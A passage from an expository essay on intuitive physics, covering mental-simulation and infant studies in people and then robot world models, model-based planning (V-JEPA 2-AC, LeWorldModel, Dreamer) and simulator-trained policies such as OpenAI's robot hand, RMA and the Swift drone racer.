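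The error persisted in further tests. To check whether people had misread the question, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues tried three wordings on 180 people in *Broken Physics* (2020) and found a gap of about 7 percentage points with each. With 100 more people and three new kinds of scene, the gaps were 10, 4 and 5 points. The group argued against simulation again in a journal article, *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021).

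### Simulating only part of a scene

Supporters of simulation answered that people do simulate, but leave out parts of the scene. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, noticed that the question about the grass does not mention the cannonball, so people may sometimes imagine only the sphere falling. The question about both events names the cannonball, so people have to include it.

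Suppose the cannonball has a 60% chance of hitting the sphere, and the sphere has a 70% chance of landing on the grass if it is hit and a 5% chance if it is not. The chance that the sphere is hit and lands on the grass is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The sphere also lands on the grass without being hit in 2% of cases, so its total chance of landing there is 44%. These answers are consistent because 44% is higher than 42%. Someone who forgets the cannonball puts the chance of landing on the grass at 5%. If people include the cannonball 87% of the time, their average answer for the grass is 0.87 × 44% + 0.13 × 5%, or about 39%. This is lower than the 42% for both events together, which is the conjunction fallacy.

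The 87% figure best fitted the answers of 60 people to 15 versions of the scene. Partial simulation also predicts where the fallacy should be absent. Across all 15 scenes, people rated the conjunction 6 points less likely than the grass alone, as they should, but in the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points more likely. The correlation between the predicted and actual gaps was 0.91.

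This reply has two limitations. The model's typical error was 13 points, which is larger than the fallacy it is meant to explain, so it is better at predicting which scenes produce larger gaps than how large those gaps are. The model also contains no physics engine, and Bass and colleagues took the chance of a hit, and the chances of landing on the grass with and without a hit, from people's own ratings. The fit supports the idea that people leave out objects that a question does not mention, but it would be just as good if people had produced those ratings by rules of thumb.

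People may have to leave things out when they imagine physical events. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman, 2025) reports nine experiments with 313 people in all. Participants watched a bouncing ball vanish and judged when it would have hit the ground. They did this well with one ball and badly with two. Their answers fitted a model in which people imagine one object moving and then the other, although Balaban and Ullman had expected a limit of three or four objects.

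People did much better when both balls stayed visible, so the difficulty lies in imagining the motion. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) reports that offering them money made no difference. In an earlier version of the study, *The capacity limits of mental simulation* (2024), strong cues that the objects belonged together weakened the limit but did not remove it.

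If people can simulate only one object at a time, that would explain why they lose track of which of two balls lands first, because following the balls in turn makes it hard to compare their timing. The limit is harder to reconcile with the towers, where ten blocks fall and collide at once and a full simulation has to move them all together. People may treat a tower as a single object, or imagine only the first block to slip, but either would be a much simpler simulation than the one whose answers matched theirs so well. This is a reason for caution about that match, since a detailed simulator can predict people's ratings even if people produce them in some other way.

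### Problems that need no simulation

In *The scope and limits of simulation in automated reasoning* (2016), Davis and Marcus make the broader objection that simulation is the wrong method for many everyday questions, even for a computer. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues give the example of a closed can half full of sand. To simulate shaking it, a computer would have to work out the collisions of all the grains, but a person who only wants to know whether the sand stays inside needs one rule about closed containers.

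Containers also show the problem of missing information. A physics engine needs a complete description of a scene before it can start. Someone who receives a sealed parcel knows that the contents are still inside without knowing their number, shape or weight. A simulator could reach the same conclusion by trying thousands of possible contents and finding that none gets out, but this would be inefficient.

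People sometimes predict an outcome without simulating the whole event. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A noisy simulation matched their answers except when the layout allowed only one answer, for instance because the ball had to cross one target to reach the other. In those cases, people reached an answer much earlier than the simulation did.

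People may also switch methods when a simulation would take too long. In *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 42 students estimated how far they would have to tilt each of 54 cups before a marble fell out. They overestimated the small angles by about 8° on average, and underestimated angles above roughly 65° by about 10°. A noisy simulation reproduced the first error but not the second, whatever its settings. A weighted sum of the cup's shape, the marbles' shape and size, and how full the cup was reproduced the second.

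Simulating the cup tilting at constant speed takes longer for larger angles, so Li and colleagues propose that people simulate short events and use a rule for long ones. Their combined model had a typical error of 10°, compared with 12° for the rule alone and 17° for simulation alone. The advantage over the rule is small, and they chose the switching point using the same answers they used to test the model.

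### What infants expect

If people predict physical events, they might have learned to or been born with some of the mechanisms for it. Ullman and colleagues suggest that evolution could have given infants something like the basic design of a game engine. Infants can't answer questions, but researchers can time how long they look at things.

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985) showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then stood a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the other, it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already grown bored with that movement. They did not look longer at it when the box stood beside the screen,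 out of its path.

The violation-of-expectation method compares infants' reactions to an impossible event with their reactions to a matched possible one. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists and that one solid object cannot pass through another. The psychologist Jean Piaget had dated the first of these abilities several months later, when infants begin to search for hidden things. Spelke went further and argued that a few principles guide infants from the start, including that objects persist and move along unbroken paths, and that later learning builds on them. Other expectations come later. In-Kyeong Kim and Spelke (1992) found that seven-month-olds, but not five-month-olds, looked longer when a ball sped up as it rolled uphill or slowed down as it rolled downhill.

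Critics of the method object that infants may look longer at an event because it interests them for reasons unrelated to physics. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer (1999) found that infants looked longer at the full swing of the screen in the drawbridge experiment even with no box there, and argued that infants like to watch more movement. Infants may also prefer a familiar display if they have not finished studying it, and the impossible event in the drawbridge experiment was the familiar one.

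Other experiments avoid these problems. Baillargeon and Marcia Graber (1987) had a toy rabbit, either short or tall, pass behind a screen with a window high up in it. The rabbit never appeared in the window, which was impossible for the tall rabbit because it should have been visible there. Infants aged five and a half months looked longer when the rabbit was tall, even though both rabbits moved the same way.

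Even so, knowledge revealed by looking may be of little use for acting. Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada (2000) found that two-year-olds, asked to find a ball that had dropped behind a screen, ignored a solid shelf that must have stopped it. Noticing an impossible event is easier than predicting where a ball will be, and a robot usually has to predict. The same caution applies to tests of AI systems modelled on the looking studies, such as those in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018).

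The infant studies do not show how much physical knowledge is innate. By five months, an infant has watched objects for hundreds of hours. The expectations that appear between five and seven months could come from that experience or from brain maturation, and looking times alone cannot show which.

### What human prediction implies for machines

The strongest argument for extending the simulation account from people to machines is flexibility. Battaglia and colleagues point out that one simulator can answer many questions about a scene, including new ones, whereas a mapping from scenes to answers would have to cover each kind of question and still be learnable from one person's experience. A robot facing an unfamiliar task would benefit in the same way. But *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that a system of rules could be comparably general if its rules described how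 objects behave across many situations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science finds no strong consensus on which account is correct.

Human performance is good evidence that some ability to predict is useful, but weak evidence that a robot needs a detailed simulator. If people simulate, they seem to run only a few rough simulations, covering short periods and few objects, and they use rules when those are enough. Bass and colleagues suggest that AI systems may do badly at physical prediction partly because engineers build them to predict everything in a scene, sometimes down to the pixels.

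The comparison with robots is weaker still for two reasons. Battaglia's engine received the true position of every block, with some noise added, whereas a robot must work out from its cameras what objects are there. Also, most of these experiments asked people to judge what objects on a screen would do by themselves. Davis and colleagues observe that much everyday physical reasoning is about the effects of one's own actions, and that research on intuitive physics has paid little or no attention to reasoning about the human body. A robot deciding how hard to push a box also faces a problem about the effects of its own actions.

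## Planning with a learned model

A robot with a camera lacks the ready-made scene description and hand-written laws of motion that Battaglia's simulator had, but a neural network can learn from recordings to predict the effects of the robot's actions. The robot can then try out different actions in the model before it moves, as Craik described.

### The planning loop

Most robots that plan with a learned model use some version of model predictive control. When a photograph shows the robot its goal, the loop runs like this:

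1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image as latent states.
2. Propose a few hundred random sequences of actions.
3. Run the model on each sequence. It predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the second, and so on.
4. Score each sequence by the distance between its last predicted state and the goal state.
5. Keep the best tenth or so, propose new sequences close to those, and return to step 3. Stop after ten to thirty rounds.
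6. Carry out the first action, take a new image and start again.

The search in steps 2 to 5 is the cross-entropy method, which dates from 1997. It needs many predictions. In a simulated block-pushing task, *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used 300 sequences of five steps each and refined them for up to 30 rounds, or up to 45,000 predictions for one plan.

The loop suits neural networks because it only runs the model forwards. The friction-estimating robot in the box example rearranged the sliding formula to get the speed it needed, but a large network has no formula to rearrange, so the robot tries out guesses in the model. On the waxed floor, the model predicts that shoves of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1 m/s will send the box 0.13, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.51 m. Shoves of 0.7 and 0.8 m/s come closest to the 0.3 m target, so the next guesses cluster around 0.75 m/s, and after a few rounds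 the search settles near the right answer of 0.77 m/s. To slide the box 0.5 m instead, the robot runs the same search with a new goal and needs no further training.

### Training a policy inside the model

A policy can also train on the model's predicted outcomes before the robot acts, much as it might train in a hand-written simulator. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's world-model projects to *World Models*, a 2018 paper in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained game-playing agents this way. Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the idea into a series of systems called Dreamer.

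Dreamer alternates between learning a model and training a policy. It fits the model to recorded experience, so that the model can predict the next latent state and the reward, and reconstruct the camera image from the latent state. To train the policy, it starts from recorded situations, lets the policy choose actions for 15 predicted steps, and adjusts the policy towards choices that lead to more reward. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward after the fifteenth step, so the model doesn't have to predict further. After training, the policy acts directly, without predicting outcomes to compare actions. Maes and colleagues describe the world model as no longer needed at that point, although the policy still takes its input from the model's encoder and memory.

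Philipp Wu and colleagues tested the Dreamer algorithm on physical robots in *DayDreamer* (2022). A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or anyone resetting it. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. A model-free method with the same hour of practice learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. Two robot arms also learned with Dreamer to pick up and place objects using camera images.

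Hafner and colleagues published the third version, DreamerV3, in *Nature* in 2025. With one fixed configuration, it beat methods specialised for particular domains on more than 150 simulated tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. These results show that a learned model can greatly reduce the real practice needed in training. They aren't evidence for planning at run time, because Dreamer doesn't do any.

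Dreamer's policy is trained on specific rewards, so a new task requires more training even if the model already covers the physics. A planner can pursue a new goal immediately, but it must search every time it acts.

### How errors build up

Every prediction in a long plan starts from the previous prediction, mistakes included. Suppose each step adds 1 mm of error and multiplies the error already there by 1.1, as might happen if a slightly misplaced push turns a box, and the turned box makes the next push land further off. After n steps the total is

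10 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) mm.

The total error is about 6 mm after 5 steps, 16 mm after 10, 57 mm after 20 and 1.2 m after 50. Halving the error added at each step would let the robot predict only about seven steps further before the total reached 1.2 m.

Replanning is the standard remedy for accumulating prediction errors. A robot that plans five steps and takes only one can then replace its predictions with a new image before the errors matter much. This does not make the model more accurate, but it keeps the robot from acting on its worst predictions.

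A robot with a short planning horizon acts greedily. To put a cup on a plate, the gripper must first go to the cup, which may take it away from the plate. A planner that looks one step ahead and compares the result with a photograph of the cup on the plate would give that move a low score. Longer plans avoid this, but the number of possible action sequences grows much faster than the length of the plan. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10 billion of ten.

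*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks up to four models, each taking steps twice as long as the one below. The top model plans coarsely towards the goal, its first predicted state becomes the target for the model below, and the bottom model outputs the actions. To look 48 steps ahead, the third level needs only 12 predictions. Under the error rule above, 12 steps produce 21 mm of error and 48 produce nearly a metre, so even if each coarse prediction added ten times as much error as a fine one, the total would be about 0.2 m. Longer steps limit this growth only if it comes from the model, and not if the physics itself magnifies small differences, as when a tall stack starts to wobble.

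In a simulated maze that a four-legged "ant" has to walk through, planning with a three-level model raised success from 18% to 73% and used less computation at run time. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. The higher levels kept the ant's position in the maze, which is what matters for choosing a route, but not its leg positions. The three-level model did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because most of the recorded episodes were too short to train it well.

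### Searching for the model's mistakes

A planner picks whichever plan looks best according to its model, and a plan can look best because the model is wrong about it. This makes random model errors more of a problem than they would be if the robot picked its plans at random.

Suppose a robot compares 8,000 plans that would all end 10 cm from the goal. If the model's predictions are typically off by 2 cm, independently for each plan, the plan that looks best will seem to end about 7.5 cm closer to the goal than it does. The robot therefore picks a plan that is predicted to end 2 or 3 cm from the goal but actually ends 10 cm away. Comparing more plans widens this gap.

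Policies trained inside a model run the same risk. In one of Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments, an agent that had to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of a video game found a way of moving that stopped the copy's monsters from firing. It scored about 2,090 out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but about 190 in the real game, no better than moving at random. Adding randomness to the model's predictions made this trick unreliable. An agent trained in the noisier copy scored lower inside the model than the first agent had, but about 1,090 in the real game.

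Other remedies keep the search close to the model's training data. In the tests of V-JEPA 2-AC described below, each action could move the robot's hand by at most about 13 cm, because larger movements were rare in that data. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) trains a network to propose plans and rewards it for reaching the goal and for staying near demonstrated behaviour. The drawback is that a planner confined to familiar actions can combine them in new ways but can't find an unfamiliar one that would work better.

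### Predicting pixels or latent states

The obvious thing for a learned model to predict is the next camera image. The main objection comes from Yann LeCun, who set out a design for a robot brain in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). LeCun notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than a machine would need by trial and error. He attributes this to people already knowing how the world works, mostly from watching it. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*'s (2026) summary of the argument, much of what people call common sense comes from a model that distinguishes what is likely, what is plausible and what is impossible. LeCun therefore proposes that a machine learn a world model from observation and use it to plan. His design also has a faster, reactive mode, which the system can train on the results of its own planning.

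The argument gives good reason to learn from video. Its last step is weaker, because a direct policy could also use knowledge learned from video. Some WAMs do roughly this.

LeCun objects to predicting pixels because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. A leaf in the background, for example, may blow left or right, and a network that minimises its average pixel error will predict a blur of both. Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possibility, but they still use computation to model the leaf. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can leave it out. An encoder network turns the present and future images into latent states, and a predictor network predicts the future state from the present one. Training does not require the latent states to contain enough detail to redraw the image.

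The design has an easy way to cheat. If the encoder turns every image into the same list of zeros, the predictor can always answer "zeros" and never be wrong. This is representational collapse, and it would make planning impossible, since every outcome would look identical to the goal. There are several ways to prevent it:

- *DINO-WM* uses an encoder that somebody else has already trained on images and keeps it frozen.
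- V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, takes its prediction targets from a second copy of the encoder. This copy's weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, and the training error does not adjust it directly, which removes the easy route to the all-zeros answer.
- *LeWorldModel* adds a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution. The penalty projects the states onto 1,024 random directions and checks each projection against a bell curve. Collapsed states would produce a single spike, which fails the check in every direction.

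In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, Ani Majumdar (2026) argues for predicting pixels. Majumdar, a roboticist at Princeton University, was persuaded by LeCun's argument until working with Google's video model Veo. Predicting the next frames is an unambiguous task that cannot collapse. Researchers can measure the quality of a video directly, whereas a JEPA's training error may have little to do with how well a robot plans with it. A video model can stand in for the world when testing a policy that takes images as input. Companies will also keep improving video generators whether or not robots need them.

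The deeper question in Majumdar's essay is whether predictable features are the useful ones. In an *H-JEPA* experiment with simulated rooms, the higher levels kept the agent's position, which the task required, and ignored a distracting object that occasionally jumped to a random place. But a person who might step through a doorway is also hard to predict, and a robot that left people out of its latent state for that reason would be dangerous.

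Majumdar reports that all video models used in robotics make objects duplicate, vanish or change shape, and produce poor results beyond 20 to 30 seconds. Majumdar expected these models to dominate robotics for two or three years, but would bet on JEPAs being a critical part of robot world models in about five years, once tasks get longer.

Experiments have not settled whether a world model should be trained to reconstruct images. When Maes and colleagues also trained *LeWorldModel* to do this, their planner's success rate at block-pushing fell from 96% to 86%, though the result varied a good deal between training runs. In DreamerV3, by contrast, most of the performance depends on reconstructing images. The results probably differ because Dreamer has nothing else to keep its latent states informative, while *LeWorldModel* already has a penalty that does this.

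### V-JEPA 2-AC: planning on robot arms in new labs

The best-known test of planning in latent states on physical robots is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which came out of Meta while LeCun was there and follows his approach. The team first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, with no information about anyone's actions. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The predictor learned from the video and the position of the robot's hand, without information about the task or whether it succeeded.

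Assran and colleagues tested the resulting model on arms of the same make in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with new objects and no further training. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model from 2024 trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on all of Droid. Each task had ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
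| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the differences, even with so few trials, except for moving the box. The test shows that planning worked with little robot data, but not how much planning contributed to the differences, because the two systems differ in other ways. V-JEPA 2-AC was also pretrained on the million hours of video, and a direct policy built on the same encoder might have done much better than Octo.

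The comparison with a pixel-predicting planner is cleaner, because the team gave the same search procedure to Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after training it on Droid too. In the second laboratory, Cosmos failed every pick-and-place trial, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. They tied at 20% on grasping the box. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and compared ten times as many candidates, so each of its predictions was about 150 times faster. V-JEPA 2-AC is faster because its predictor gets to the next state in one pass, without having to generate a picture. Its description of the scene is not smaller, since V-JEPA 2 describes a frame with about 360,000 numbers, more than the 197,000 colour values in the image.

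Three kinds of human help made the task easier. For pick-and-place, the robot received photographs of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, and switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. The team also tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked, because the model must infer from the image which direction is forwards, and the robot's base is often out of view. Finally, the cap on the size of each action kept the search within the range of the training data.

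### LeWorldModel and its surprise test

*LeWorldModel* is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and represents each image as 192 numbers. Maes, LeCun and colleagues trained its encoder and predictor together from raw images in a few hours on one graphics processor. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than *DINO-WM*.

All its tests were in simulation. On Push-T, in which the agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position, it succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for *DINO-WM* and 78% for PLDM, the closest earlier method. It did slightly worse than *DINO-WM* at moving a cube with a simulated arm, and worse than both methods at the simplest task, walking between two rooms. Each goal was close by, a state that the recorded data reached 25 time steps after the start.

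A probe trained on the cube task could recover the cube's position from the 192 numbers almost perfectly, but could barely recover its orientation. The same was true of the larger model. A planner using those latent states would have little information about orientation if the task required turning the cube to face the right way.

The team also ran a version of the violation-of-expectation experiments used with infants. They measured surprise as the gap between the predicted and the actual next state, and compared ordinary recordings with ones in which an object suddenly changed colour or objects jumped to random places. The jumps clearly raised surprise in all three environments. The colour changes raised it less, and the increase was not statistically significant.

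Maes and colleagues read this as sensitivity to physical events over visual ones. A simpler reading is that the latent state encodes position but little about colour. Blocks don't change colour by themselves, so a model that had fully learned how blocks behave should register both events as unexpected. Ignoring colour helps a robot push blocks but would not help one sort laundry. The test is also easier than it seems, because a model can detect that a block has jumped across the table if it has learned only that things stay near where they were. Predicting where a shoved block will stop requires more knowledge, and the planning results are better evidence of that ability.

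### The newest planners

The most recent gains have come from step 4 of the loop, the score. Scoring an action by the distance between the predicted state and the goal is unreliable when the action's result is uncertain. Suppose one way of releasing a ball sends it 10 cm left or 10 cm right with equal probability, and the goal is the spot on the left. Another way always leaves it 8 cm from the goal. A typical predictor gives the average outcome, which for the first release is the middle, 10 cm from the goal. The planner therefore chooses the second release, which never reaches the goal, over the first, which reaches it half the time.

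Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, score a plan by how probable the model makes the goal. They add noise to a future state and train the predictor to restore it, given the actions. To score a plan, they add noise to the goal and check how well the predictor restores it. The restoration is good if the plan's actions could lead to the goal. When the noise hides the goal completely, this score reduces to the older distance. In a simulated environment with uncertain outcomes, planning with the new score reached the goal in 86% of cases, compared with 38% for the distance.

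On a physical robot arm, the method completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal photograph, compared with 60 using the distance, and 94 of 100 from typed instructions. Accepting typed instructions removes one limit of V-JEPA 2-AC, which needed a goal photograph. For each instruction, the system generates several possible goal states and adds up their scores, which may make it less dependent on the details of one picture. The method also replaces step-by-step predictions with a single pass per candidate, so in one maze benchmark it matched *DINO-WM* in a sixteenth of the time. Its horizon is still limited, because its score ranks the correct actions no better than chance for goals further ahead than the model's training covered.

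LeCun now pursues the JEPA approach at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The company's launch statement, reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), repeats the 2022 argument against generative models, that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable. FutureSearch (2026) found that by late November 2026 the company had released papers and code but no product or official model. One of the papers is *H-JEPA*, co-written by LeCun and others at the company. Its test on physical-robot data used recorded video from Droid. Adding levels made the plans match the recordings better and reduced the computing needed, but no robot carried out the plans.

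### Against direct policies

On physical robots, planning's clear win over a direct policy came on short tasks in unfamiliar laboratories, with little robot data and goals that a photograph could show. The new rooms and cups mostly changed what the camera saw and where things were, whereas the dispute about world models is largely about changes in how things behave. None of the trials above deliberately varied friction or weight. Hu and colleagues' newer experiment compared two ways of planning, so its 85 successes in 100 trials don't show whether a good policy would have done as well.

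Planning with a learned model has not outperformed other methods where speed matters. V-JEPA 2-AC needs 16 seconds to choose a movement, about 400 times the control cycle of most of Brooks's robots, and it finishes each movement before planning the next. That delay is acceptable for a cup resting on a table, but a sliding box would move in the meantime. On the easy task of reaching a position, planning did no better than Octo. For long tasks, it still needs photographs of intermediate steps or a hierarchy of models, which has so far controlled only simulated bodies.

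In response, designers of planners are moving some of the work into training. *WARP-JEPA* keeps the models of an *H-JEPA* hierarchy frozen and trains a network that runs the world model while generating candidate plans. The robot can then choose the best of 32 plans without further predictions, instead of refining hundreds of guesses over many rounds. It still uses its world model before it moves, but it now relies mostly on a trained network to propose good actions, much as it would with a policy.

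## Robots trained in a simulator that act without one

The newest planners do some of their work in training instead of at run time, and another family of robots has done nearly all of it in training for years. Their builders write a physics simulator by hand, train a policy in it by trial and error, and then run the policy on the physical robot without the simulator. Robots trained this way race drones, walk over rubble and turn objects in their fingers. They are the best evidence that a robot can have fast physical skills without simulating its options before it moves. They still need a model of physics for training, because nearly all their practice takes place in the simulator.

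### Training in many wrong simulators

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, and no simulator can eliminate it. The performance gap, usually called the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between how well a policy performs in simulation and in reality. It can be small even when the simulator is inaccurate, if the policy tolerates the inaccuracies.

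Trial and error teaches a policy whatever earns reward, including ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes, so it does not by itself make the policy tolerant of those mistakes. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned video game, for example, the agent found a way to stop the monsters from firing. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which builders train the policy in a huge number of slightly different simulators so that no single set of errors is worth exploiting. They hope that the real world will behave like one more variant.

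OpenAI tried this on a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*). Its crude simulator treated contacts as rigid and applied force directly at the joints, whereas tendons move the real hand. For each attempt, the training program randomly chose new physical values. Masses ranged from half to one and a half times their measured values, friction varied by 30% either way, and the block's size by 5%. The program also added delays, slack in the motors, sensor noise and small random pushes that stood in for anything the simulator left out. For the network that located the block in camera images, it varied colours, lighting and camera positions.

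On the physical hand, the policy made a median of 13 correct turns in a row over ten trials, each capped at 50. A policy trained without any randomisation had a median of zero. Leaving out only the variation in physics, or only the extra effects such as delays and slack, gave a median of two. Reaching the same skill in simulation took about 100 years of simulated practice with randomisation, compared with three without it. Even with randomisation, the policy did much worse on the physical hand than in simulation, where its median was 50.

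The ranges were a weak point because people had chosen them manually for one version of the hardware. When OpenAI reran the same policy a year later on a modified version of the robot hand, its average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated the choice of ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their training starts in a single simulator set to measured values. It repeatedly sets one quantity to the edge of its range and tests the policy there, widening the range if the policy does well and narrowing it if it does badly.

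The table shows average successes out of 50 on the block task. "Small" to "largest" are stages of automatic randomisation, each with wider ranges than the last.

| Randomisation in training | In simulation | On the physical hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
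| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies trained with wider ranges did better on the robot hand at every stage. The last two policies also had far more training, so the fairest comparison is between "chosen by hand" and "large", which had equal training time and computing power. "Large", the automatic version, did five times as well on the robot hand.

The same method produced a policy that could manipulate a Rubik's cube after roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. In ten trials of a long sequence of 43 turns and flips, using a cube with sensors inside, it finished twice and got at least halfway six times. When it had to judge the cube's state from cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished. Conventional puzzle software worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy moved the cube. This division is sensible because the puzzle's rules are known exactly, but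 nobody could write down exactly how the cube would slip against the robot's fingers.

### What the policy's memory holds

Randomisation alone cannot solve the problem of the sliding box. Suppose a robot trains on floors with friction coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but cannot tell which floor it is on, so it has to use one speed for all three. The speed with the smallest average squared error is about 0.89 m/s, which sends the box 0.40, 0.20 and 0.13 m respectively. The target is 0.3 m, so the policy misses it on every floor it trained on. A policy that remembers how far a nudge moved the box can hit the target on all three.

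Both OpenAI policies had memory, provided by a recurrent network that carries information from one moment to the next. On the physical hand, two versions without memory in the policy reached medians of only 3.5 and 3, compared with 13 with memory. In a simulator without randomisation, the versions with and without memory did equally well. So memory helped only when the physics varied, which is what we would expect if the policy used it to work out which physics it was dealing with.

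Andrychowicz and colleagues used a probe to look for this. After five seconds of handling, the probe could predict from the policy's memory whether the block was bigger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody had trained the policy to store the block's size. Akkaya and colleagues repeated the test on the Rubik's cube policy and could predict the cube's size more than 80% of the time, but its mass only 50–60% of the time. They suggest that mass matters less there because that policy turns the cube slowly and deliberately. The block policy tosses its block, and its memory held more information about mass. This fits Nayebi's point that an agent need not register differences that don't matter for its goals.

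The interference experiments are better evidence than probing, because a probe can find information that a policy never uses. Akkaya and colleagues ran thousands of simulated trials in which the policy flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they instead changed the physics, the policy dropped the cube more often than after a wipe, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. Information about the dynamics seems to guide this policy's movements, although these tests took place only in simulation.

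Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for four-legged robots, separates estimating from acting. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy in simulation using 17 numbers that a real robot could not observe. These described the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A network compressed them into eight numbers, which the policy received along with the positions and speeds of the robot's joints.

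They then trained a second network to estimate the same eight numbers from the last half second of movement. This is possible because a leg never moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the ground and the load. On the physical robot, the policy sets the legs' targets 100 times a second, and the second network updates its estimate ten times a second.

With plastic over its feet, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. Two of the eight numbers shifted when it began to slip and did not shift back while the surface was slippery. It carried 12 kg, its own weight, although the heaviest load in training was 6 kg. It also walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training included no stairs. With the estimating network switched off, it mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward. The indoor tests had only five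 trials each, so the percentages are rough.

The simulated comparisons used thousands of trials. Conditions changed while the robot walked, and ranged slightly beyond those in training.

| What the policy knew about its conditions | Success |
|---|---|
| The true values | 76.2% |
| Eight numbers estimated from recent movement | 73.5% |
| Nothing, but trained to be robust to the variation | 62.4% |
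| Estimates of the 17 physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |

Explicitly estimating friction, mass and other physical values worked worse than estimating nothing. Kumar and colleagues argue that these values are hard to separate because different combinations can have identical effects on the robot's motion. They also argue that separating them is unnecessary, since the eight numbers only need to lead to the right action.

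A box-sliding robot built this way would train on floors with friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, the range in *RMA*. The right speed for a 0.3 m slide rises from 0.54 to 5.1 m/s over that range. After the robot nudged the box, the estimating network would output something that varies with friction, and the policy would turn it into a speed. In effect, the two networks would have learned the scaling robot's square-root rule.

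### Correcting the simulator with real flights

A policy that must cope with every floor tends to be cautious on all of them. Another approach is to make the simulator more accurate. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes work from 2018 in which randomisation alone did not get a four-legged robot to walk, and its builders first had to improve the simulated motors. The next year, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations in their simulator with a neural network fitted to real motors. Policies trained there worked on the physical robot at once and could get it up after a fall. Part of that simulator's physics was therefore learned from data instead of written by hand.

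In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for the drone racer Swift in a detailed simulator, then flew it on the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's exact position. They measured how much the drone's real motion differed from the simulated motion and how much its estimate of its position differed from its true position. They added statistical models of both errors to the simulator and continued training there.

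Swift then raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races, including at least half of its races against each pilot. It also recorded the fastest race, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

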